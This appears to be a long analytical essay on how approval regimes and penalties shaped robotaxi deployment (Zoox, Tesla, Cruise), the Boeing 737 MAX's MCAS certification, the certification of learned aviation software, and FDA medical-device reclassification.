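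Zoox at first tried to avoid requesting an exemption from federal vehicle standards by certifying its own vehicle in 2022. InsideEVs reported that NHTSA's inspectors found "multiple noncompliances". In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that its reading of the standards was reasonable, noting that NHTSA had previously accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were not required. It still requested the exemption, on the understanding that its cars could keep running while the agency considered the request.

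In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) let Zoox run a demonstration service without fares. The agency's letter set speed limits for each area, 25 mph in San Francisco and up to 45 mph around Las Vegas, and limited Zoox to 50 cars in use until it had filed a full month's report. Zoox also had to report injuries within one business day and give NHTSA 45 days to consider any change in how it operated. The commercial exemption followed a year later, about four years after Zoox certified the vehicle.

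Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable federal standard, an approach Zoox had abandoned. It began a commercial service with the car in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to such a car, according to the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

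The agency followed up with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. One concerns the braking standard, which states, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The agency also asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla answered by an extended deadline of October 30 but marked the entire file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). As of a week before that deadline, the agency had not announced any finding of a violation, according to *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

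| Vehicle | Manual controls | Federal route | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's current cars | Kept | Self-certification | Paid service, no exemption needed |
| Cruise Origin | None | Applied for an exemption in 2022 | Never approved, halted in 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxi | None | Self-certified in 2022, then applied | Up to 2,500 a year until July 2028 |
| Tesla Cybercab | None | Self-certification | Paid service, under investigation |

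Tesla's choice makes commercial sense. An exemption would have taken about a year and then limited it to 2,500 cars a year, when it already has about 1,000. The known penalty for noncompliance is modest by comparison. At the $21,000 per vehicle that Tesla cited in the Miami case, the penalty for 1,000 cars would be $21m. An order to stop using the cars would be far more damaging, but Zoox's cars stayed on the road through years of investigation, so Tesla had some reason to expect the same.

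Zoox waited for permission, which came with a cap, monthly reports and a kill switch, while Tesla has so far expanded without any of them. If NHTSA ends the Cybercab investigation without a serious penalty, few other companies will see much reason to apply for permission.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA plans to make most of these exemptions unnecessary. On June 25, 2026, it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated driving system will ever drive (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The limits on stopping distance would stay, and any car that a person can also drive would still need a brake pedal. The agency is revising all eight standards from which Zoox needed exemptions.

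The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) that by early December 2026 NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards for cars without manual controls, and that its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the final rules should come soon. Until then, the existing standards remain in force, as NHTSA stressed when it announced the Cybercab investigation.

Rules on driving behaviour will take longer. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5m partnership with a consortium from SAE, the body that defines the levels of automation. *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, from NHTSA, describes the aim as the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Tests would put a car through staged traffic scenes with movable dummy vehicles and pedestrians. IT之家 reports that several companies have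 already taken part in trials at a mock intersection.

Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so a test must give the same result whoever runs it. Judgement in traffic is hard to measure this way, unlike stopping distance. Companies would again certify their own cars, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, and could tune their software to the published test scenarios.

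Once the equipment standards change, a robotaxi like Zoox's will no longer need an exemption, and NHTSA will lose that chance to impose terms like those it set for Zoox. If the new rules on pedals arrive in early 2027 and the driving standards only in 2029 or later, robotaxis without manual controls will face less federal oversight than Zoox does now for at least two years. In the meantime, the agency is updating its 2017 guidance. The guidance won't be binding, but Sidley thinks it could show what the agency regards as an unreasonable risk, and so when it might order a recall.

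Congress could close the gap but has repeatedly failed to act. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the exemption cap in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year and stopped states from regulating how automated vehicles perform. The Senate never voted on its own version. A 2026 House bill with the same name would raise the cap to 90,000. The draft BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee released in May 2026, would require makers of commercial vehicles such as trucks to document that their automated vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that these efforts appeared to have stalled.

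Preemption may matter more than the cap. Under existing law, a federal vehicle standard displaces any different state standard on the same aspect of performance, but meeting it does not protect a maker from lawsuits. States are free to judge how robotaxis drive today partly because no federal standard covers it. NHTSA has said it wants a single national standard to replace the "patchwork" of state rules. A weak federal driving standard could therefore leave the public less protected than having no federal standard, if it displaced stricter rules in a state such as California.

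### The Cruise collision

The Cruise case shows how important a state permit can be. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began a routine manoeuvre to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver in the Cruise car's place might well have hit her too, but would not have driven on knowing that she was under the car.

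The next day, Cruise staff held video meetings with several authorities, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The DMV also said that it learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video ten days after the meeting.

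The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show regulators the full video and rely on it instead of describing what happened. Poor internet connections disrupted playback in some meetings, and nobody said aloud that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The firm found bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but it did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That explanation doesn't account for the written crash report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging, or for the video Cruise showed journalists, which ended before the car moved again.

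On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service in every other state. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

Three authorities later imposed penalties, all of them for what Cruise had failed to report.

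| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5m | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

The total is about $2.1m. Cruise also settled with the victim for a reported $8m to $12m.

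In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10bn since 2016. By then Cruise had resumed driving only with humans at the wheel. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business.

GM lost $2.7bn on Cruise in 2023, or about $7.4m a day. At that rate, the three penalties equalled seven hours of losses, while a month's delay to the whole programme cost about $225m, more than a hundred times the penalties. That probably overstates the cost of the suspension, because Cruise cut its spending and laid off a quarter of its staff. GM might also have given up eventually anyway, as Waymo was pulling ahead. But even if the suspension accounted for only a hundredth of what GM had put in, it cost $100m, almost fifty times the penalties.

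A company risks its permit if it reports a bad accident candidly, but risks a fine if it hides the accident. With fines this small, a company that expected to get away with it would often be better off hiding the accident. Cruise's experience makes concealment look much worse, because the DMV treated the misrepresentation as a separate ground for taking the permit away. This will deter other companies only if they believe a regulator will find out, and in this case the DMV found out because another agency happened to tell it.

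### California and Texas

California has the most demanding entry rules of the large robotaxi markets. A company needs a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without a driver, and then one for full deployment. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers, so Zoox's federal exemption did not by itself allow paid rides in San Francisco, as InsideEVs noted.

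The state has begun to add smaller penalties to the threat of suspension. A law passed in 2026 allows fines of up to $10,000, starting in 2028, when driverless cars block emergency responders. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. That month Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars after one had trouble driving through heavy smoke.

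The maximum fine of $10,000 per incident is too small to influence companies much on its own. If better software for emergency scenes cost a company $1m, it would have to prevent at least 100 such fines to pay for itself through avoided fines alone. The law may still matter because it creates a record of incidents, and a regulator can use a long record to justify restricting a permit.

Texas long required no state permit for driverless cars, and a 2017 law stopped its cities from making their own rules. In 2026, the state began requiring companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles for commercial driverless service. Companies get it mainly by declaring, for example, that their cars can obey traffic laws, carry insurance and meet federal standards, and by giving emergency services a plan for handling the vehicles. The department can suspend or revoke the authorization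 if the cars endanger the public.

Texas now has an operating permit like California's, but grants it largely on the basis of the company's own statements. The declaration about federal standards depends on the manufacturer's self-certification, so any weakness in the federal system also affects the Texas permit. A federal finding against the Cybercab could therefore put Tesla's position in Texas at risk too.

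### Do companies choose places by their rules?

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit, and the DMV revoked the cars' registrations. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor had publicly invited it. Arizona's lighter rules let Uber start testing sooner, but the state suspended the company's testing after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe in March 2018.

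Tesla's recent choices fit the same pattern. It launched the Cybercab in Austin, added Dallas in November 2026 and planned to open in Miami on December 10, according to IT之家. In the San Francisco area, it has run a ride service with human drivers, 财联社 reported in June. Tesla's Texas rides, offered at the same time and with much the same technology, were driverless.

The rules don't explain other companies' choices as well. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox all went to San Francisco early, despite California's permit requirements. They had engineers nearby, and the city has rich customers, dense traffic and little parking. The southern states also attract robotaxis for reasons besides lax regulation. Zoox is not allowed to drive in heavy rain, snow or ice, which makes Las Vegas more useful than Boston, and Tesla has its headquarters and a factory in Austin.

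On this evidence, state rules affect where a company launches first and whether it puts a human in the car more than they affect which cities it eventually serves. The effect is probably strongest for a company with little driverless mileage to show a regulator. Waymo has a long record, so California's requirements burden it less, and they keep out rivals that can't meet them.

### Complaints about delay and about weak checks

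The industry complains that outdated standards hold back cars that might save lives. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, made this case in support of Zoox's application. The complaint is fair as far as equipment goes. NHTSA spent most of a year considering whether a driverless car needs windshield wipers, which are meant to help a driver see, with little clear benefit to the public. The delay also distorts design, because the surest way to get past the federal rules has been to keep a steering wheel, whether or not it makes the car safer.

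Reason adds that Zoox now has an incumbent's advantage, because NHTSA has promised oversight that will evolve with the company's technology. A change in July makes waiting less costly for companies that follow Zoox, because NHTSA can now exempt cars built before it grants the exemption, so production can start during the wait. This favours companies that can afford to build cars they may not be allowed to use.

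Safety advocates complain that driverless cars reach the public with too little proof that they are safe. Cathy Chase, who heads a highway safety group, told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe" and that the government seemed to be favouring mass deployment. Her first claim is too strong if it covers every company, since Waymo has published crash data from many millions of driverless miles. But a good record at Waymo doesn't show how safe Tesla's Cybercab is. Federal law did not require Tesla to show this before launch, whereas Britain plans to authorise the driving itself.

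The complaints that federal review is too slow and that it is too lax can both be right, because review is slow for vehicles without pedals and almost absent for driving software. Shifting effort from pedals to software would address much of both complaints, provided someone can design a good test of how the software drives.

Stricter entry checks also have limits. In August 2023, less than eight weeks before the collision, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By then Cruise had passed every stage of the strictest permit system it faced, and none of the stages had revealed that its cars might pull over with a person trapped underneath.

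## The Boeing 737 MAX: how certification rules shaped a flight-control system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, an automatic system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. MCAS was conventional software that followed rules engineers had written, not AI. The case is relevant to AI because official inquiries used Boeing's own records to document how an approval regime shaped the design of an automated system.

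Airliners are regulated much more strictly than robotaxis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design, including its software, and issue a type certificate before the maker can sell the plane. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, and both the agency and Boeing have suggested that the plane complied with the rules.

### Amending a certificate from 1967

In early 2011 Boeing expected to replace the 737 with a completely new aircraft. Airbus had just launched the A320neo, which burned less fuel, and American Airlines, for years an exclusive Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff.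 It cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3bn, against $10bn for a new aircraft.

The choice also let Boeing amend a type certificate from 1967. Under the FAA's rule on changed products, a heavily altered aircraft must meet current safety standards. But the maker can ask for exceptions by arguing that the change does not affect some part of the design, that the newer standard would add little safety, or that complying would be impractical. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous model, the 737 NG.

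One exception concerned cockpit alerts. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In 2012 Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost of adding one was out of proportion to the safety gained, and wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts think such a system would have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

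An exception of this kind depends on the same comparison as the basic accident model, between the cost of a precaution and the harm it prevents. But the company seeking the exception supplies the figures, and Boeing included the cost of retraining pilots in its argument.

The old airframe also created the need for MCAS. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. In one required test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column also did not resist as smoothly as the rules demand. Boeing tried adding small vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. MCAS would move the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

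### The price of simulator training

Airlines wanted their 737 NG pilots to move to the MAX with as little training as possible. Boeing made it a design objective to have the FAA require only "Level B" training, a computer course without simulator sessions. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, at least $1m off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200m and about $390m.

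Under the contract, Boeing would have owed the money if the FAA required simulator training, whether or not the training prevented accidents, so Boeing could avoid the payment if the FAA never learned enough to require it. The $1m was also a noticeable share of the $12m to $15m that the rating agency Moody's thought Boeing made on each MAX.

The training goal soon affected other decisions. In 2013 managers rejected a computed airspeed display that could have served as a check on the sensors, partly because it might have led to simulator training. That June, staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabilizer, while still calling it MCAS internally. The description was technically accurate, which made it harder for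 a regulator to object.

### Employees who certify for the regulator

Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorizes company employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. The practice is more than 50 years old, and other countries use it too. Regulators delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best and the FAA has limited staff. The FAA is supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical work for itself. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

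The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions when these authorized representatives knew of a problem with MCAS or had agreed to play it down.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing passed this on, though at least four representatives knew |
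| June 2013 | A representative agrees to the plan to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim | Boeing presents it as a modification of Speed Trim |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a stronger MCAS that also works at lower speeds | Hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who don't know of the redesign agree |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative does not pass on the concerns |

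The 10-second result mattered because federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing relied on that response as the safeguard against a bad sensor, but kept most pilots from knowing that MCAS existed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the change to the manual.

Withholding these facts did not always break a rule. Boeing had no duty to send the FAA its internal test results, and a representative who checked compliance could do the job as written without mentioning them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Any private body licensed to regulate AI would face a similar conflict of interest if its income depended on the companies it checked.

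Moving the work back to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on rudder cables for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787.

### Did Boeing hide MCAS?

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as something new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence from regulators, but objects to how Boeing described it.

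The other inquiries it quotes support that complaint. In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had initially presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities found that separate groups had received fragments of information about MCAS. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had understood the whole system, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control.

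The inquiries disagree about the effect of the amended certificate. A special committee set up by the transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer plane, and reported that they all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet modern standards such as those for crew alerts.

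The engineer has the better argument about the alerts. It is less clear that a new certificate would have exposed the sensor problem, since the same staff could have left the same test result out of the application. The amended certificate mattered more for the incentive it gave Boeing to treat features as old wherever it could. Boeing's engineers therefore assessed MCAS as a small addition and paid too little attention to how a failure would affect the rest of the aircraft and the crew.

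### Why the threat of liability was not enough

Boeing was not judgment-proof. By January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at almost $19bn. Against a loss of that size, saving the full $390m on the Southwest contract made sense only if doing without simulators raised the chance of disaster by less than about two percentage points. (The real saving was larger, because other airlines also wanted to avoid the training.)

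Boeing's managers probably believed that the added risk was far smaller than that. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, later said he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. The accident model assumes that a company knows how each precaution changes the probability of an accident. People at Boeing had that knowledge, but Teal says he didn't, and a larger expected bill would have helped only if it had led the company to look for that information.

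### The criminal case and the 2020 reform law

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that sets pilot training. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay about $2.5bn. Of this, $1.77bn went to airlines and $500m to victims' families. The remaining $243.6m was a criminal penalty, equal to the estimated amount Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training.

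The reasoning behind Shavell's formula for punitive damages implies that a penalty equal to the gain is enough to deter an offence only if the authorities catch every offence. Boeing's other losses were much larger than the penalty, but they came from the crashes. If the deception had been discovered without a crash, the penalty would have been a larger share of Boeing's losses.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only individual prosecuted, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement and reopened the case against the company. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1bn in payments and safety spending, including a second penalty of $243.6m. The judge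 criticised the deal but dismissed the case that November, leaving Boeing without a conviction.

In a 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian crash, and the participating families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing still had to pay compensation even though the aircraft had been certified.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions answer particular failures on the MAX:

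- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command works and can fail.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new safety-critical feature before it delegates that work.
- The FAA approves the employees who act for it, and company supervisors who interfere with them face penalties.

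The disclosure duty looks the most useful, because it covers facts that Boeing's representatives knew but did not have to report. It still works only if someone in the company recognizes that a fact is critical.

The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without modern crew alerts. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss it. Boeing argued that pilots were safer with the same cockpit across the whole family, and Congress lifted the deadline for those versions, so Boeing could keep the cockpit unchanged even after two crashes. This time, however, Congress required other safety improvements in return, including an extra check on the sensor readings that had wrongly triggered MCAS.

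### Does the MAX refute the case for aviation's caution?

In August 2020, a month before the House report, Will Hunt published a study of AI in aviation. Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that Hunt interviewed practitioners and found a gentle "race to the top" on safety. Airlines and manufacturers were using AI to plan routes and predict when parts would need maintenance, but they were slow to let it control flight, and military aviation was even more cautious.

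Hunt's explanation combines regulation with self-interest. Certification is slow and expensive, which delays any return on a new safety-critical system, and companies hesitate to build one before they know what evidence the regulator will want. Companies also share an interest in public trust, because a crash makes people afraid of flying, not just of one manufacturer's planes. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew the advertisement. The study found little evidence that competition would overwhelm these pressures.

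In an article that November, Hunt (2020) also concluded that business leaders should worry less about regulation slowing AI down and help write the rules that would let them use it in safety-critical work. Without such rules, Hunt argued, a few companies would still try, but with more difficulty and a greater risk of accidents.

The MAX fits poorly with the claim about competition. Pressure from Airbus led Boeing to re-engine an old aircraft on a tight schedule, and Boeing's wish to save airlines money on training affected what it told the regulator. The industry's shared interest in trust did not prevent this, and after the first crash it may even have worked against safety. An industry that depends on public confidence has a reason to avoid accidents, but also a reason to play down a danger while it hopes to fix it quietly. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX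 fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

American airlines, however, had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on about 10 million flights a year. One disaster does not disprove the caution Hunt described. Hunt also treated the MAX as support for the argument, since companies could see from the fines, lost orders and damaged reputation how badly a failure could hurt them.

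Hunt's argument that strict rules produce caution is better read as applying only when the regulator can tell that a system is new and dangerous. When the manufacturer controls how the system is described, strict rules reward it for making a new system look like an old one. The high cost of certifying something new discouraged companies from putting AI in flight controls, but it also encouraged Boeing to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim. A neural network is harder to pass off as familiar technology, so strict rules may produce more caution with AI than they did with MCAS. They would produce less caution about an update to a network that the regulator had already approved.

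### Certifying software that learns

By the end of 2025, neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had finished a general route for certifying machine-learned components in flight-critical functions. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep changing afterwards. EASA went further in November 2025 by proposing its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, and leaves more independent systems for later.

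The difficulty comes from how aviation establishes that software is safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the traditional process. Engineers describe the aircraft's environment and what the system has to do in it, and look for ways the system could cause harm. They write safety requirements for each hazard and check that the requirements cover them all. They then specify how the system will work and verify that the finished software meets the requirements. Finally, they connect these steps in an argument supported by evidence.

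According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in verifying the software. The failures have come earlier, when the engineers' requirements missed a hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby call MCAS a typical but egregious example. The software moved the stabilizer as its designers intended, but nobody had properly addressed the likelihood and danger of one faulty sensor.

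A learned component weakens the part of the process that has worked. For example, engineers can require a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, but they can't write down which patterns of pixels count as a runway, which is why they used a network. The training images in effect become part of the specification, and they may not include an unusual runway or a low sun.

The usual checks on code don't help much with neural networks either. Engineers trace each piece of conventional flight software to a requirement and run tests that exercise every part of it. A network's code is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and a few images may be enough to run all of it. Its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. EASA's approach therefore emphasises whether the training data represent the conditions in which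 the system will operate, and how well it performs across them.

Testing alone can't show that the most critical functions are reliable enough. Regulators generally want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

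A partial solution is to add a guard, a simpler system that engineers can verify by traditional methods and that intervenes when the learned component takes the aircraft outside safe limits. The repaired MCAS has something similar, since it compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. For a network that guides a landing, a guard could enforce a maximum rate of descent. A guard that checks whether the network has missed a vehicle on the runway is much harder to build, because it would also need to recognize the vehicle.

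When an AI system has no simple guard, the obvious substitute is a pilot. The manufacturer then has a commercial reason to describe the AI as an assistant, a category that EASA's first proposal covers, and to assume the pilot will catch its mistakes. Boeing made that assumption about MCAS, although it had a test result suggesting the assumption was wrong. For a learned system, the regulator would need to see how long ordinary pilots take to notice an error they have not been told to expect.

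## Medical devices: what happened when approval and liability rules changed

Medical devices offer better evidence than accounts of single companies such as Tesla, Cruise and Boeing, which can't show what the company would have done under a different rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sometimes relaxed its requirements for one kind of device while keeping them for a similar kind, and court decisions have exposed some manufacturers to lawsuits while protecting others. Economists have used these changes to estimate how approval and liability affect innovation and safety. Most of the devices they studied contain no AI, but makers of AI devices work under the same law.

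### The three classes

Congress gave the FDA authority over all medical devices in 1976. The agency sorts them into generic types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and puts each type in one of three classes by risk. The shares in the table come from the economist Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the main evidence on what happens when a device changes class. The costs and times come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of just over 200 device companies.

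| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Tongue depressors, hospital beds | X-ray machines, fetal monitors | Pacemakers, implanted defibrillators |
| Share of device types | 41% | 56% | 2% |
| Usual route to market | Registration only | Equivalence, or 510(k) | Premarket approval |
| Average FDA-related cost | Not surveyed | $24m | $75m |
| First contact with FDA to market | Not surveyed | 31 months | 54 months |
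| Same step in Europe | Not surveyed | 7 months | 11 months |

The equivalence route, also called 510(k) after a section of the law, requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, with the same intended use and similar technology. This route usually doesn't require a clinical trial. Premarket approval requires scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective. A device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III, though since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo.

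The cost figures are probably somewhat high. Most of the responding companies were young, and device-industry and venture-capital associations sponsored the survey, according to MedCity News' *Medical device makers spend millions to meet FDA rules, study finds* (2010). Still, the routes differ enough in cost that a company has good reason to seek the cheaper one.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

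The more expensive route also protects the manufacturer in court. The 1976 law forbids states to set requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) is the leading case on what this means. A balloon catheter had ruptured while a doctor was opening Charles Riegel's clogged artery, and Riegel sued the manufacturer. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994.

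The Court held, by eight votes to one, that federal law preempted the suit, because a verdict against the approved design would in effect add a state requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability and negligence in design, testing and labelling among the claims this rules out. A patient can still sue a company that departed from what the FDA approved, for example by making a faulty unit.

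Most Class II devices have no such protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court reasoned that the FDA does not require a particular design when it only finds a device equivalent to an older one. Some Class II devices are still protected because the FDA has set specific requirements for their type. Before *Lohr*, courts often protected other Class II devices too, which matters for Rogers's results.

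A company with a borderline product could seek premarket approval to get the immunity, but on the survey's averages this would cost $51m more than the equivalence route. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability costs device makers up to 3.8% of their revenue. Even if approval removed that whole cost, the device would need total sales above about $1.3bn to recover the extra spending. Most companies are therefore better off taking the equivalence route and accepting the risk of lawsuits.

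### What happened when the FDA moved devices down a class

Rogers uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. If the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule, the difference between their changes is the rule's effect.

The study covers 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, which replaced premarket approval with the equivalence route. It also covers dozens of lower-risk types that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, so their makers no longer needed clearance. Rogers's main analysis excludes the Class III changes that manufacturers petitioned for. Patenting jumped in the year the FDA announced those changes, and companies may well ask for a lower class when they have new products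 ready.

Daily-wear soft contact lenses are one of the 12 types. The FDA announced their reclassification in 1994, about ten years after deciding on it internally. The delay was largely because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications. Extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III, so they make a natural comparison. Rogers also compared the reclassified types with others that had similar earlier records and with types that the FDA reclassified later. The results below use the comparison with similar earlier records, which he prefers.

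| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 141% | Up 63%, not statistically significant |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | Up 316% | No data, since Class I rarely needs a submission |
| New companies filing patents | Up 164% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | Possible rise | Down |

Rogers summarises the first two results for Class III as a rise of 140 to 315%. The other comparison groups show increases of up to 337%. Later patents also received two to three times as many citations, so the increase did not come only from trivial patents.

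The number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600%, but from a very low base. Before the change, the average device type attracted one such company about every 14 years, and afterwards it attracted one about every two years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews and by 50% among those with the most. Premarket approval had apparently kept out companies that did not know how to deal with the regulator.

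Some of these figures are less certain than they seem. Rogers linked patents to devices with a keyword search that also picked up related technology such as drugs. When he kept only patents that a language model judged to describe devices, the increase after the move to Class II was about two thirds as large in absolute terms. The price result is based on 15 device types with only two years of earlier prices. It is also measured in logarithms, so a fall of 0.32 means prices fell by about 27%, not 32%. When human coders instead of a language model matched devices to procedures, the fall was about 13%.

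### Did less regulation make devices safer?

After devices moved from Class III to II, Rogers found no consistent change in safety across the comparison groups, and he reports in the abstract that severe events do not increase. But his preferred comparison shows a statistically significant rise in reported hospitalisations, of about three a year for each device type. The rise may reflect greater use of the devices, but Rogers couldn't check this because he could link too few Class III types to medical procedures. The study therefore doesn't establish that the reclassification was harmless.

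After device types moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than expected from the comparison. Deaths were perhaps 40 to 70% lower, though the statistical support was weaker. The chance that at least one patent in a device type mentioned safety roughly doubled.

The estimated fall in hospitalisations is relative to the comparison devices. Before deregulation, an average device type had one reported hospitalisation every seven years, while the estimated reduction is about 1.8 a year. Reports cannot fall below zero, so they must have risen for the comparison devices and risen much less, if at all, for the deregulated ones. The rise is partly because manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database only in 1996, the year of the first deregulation.

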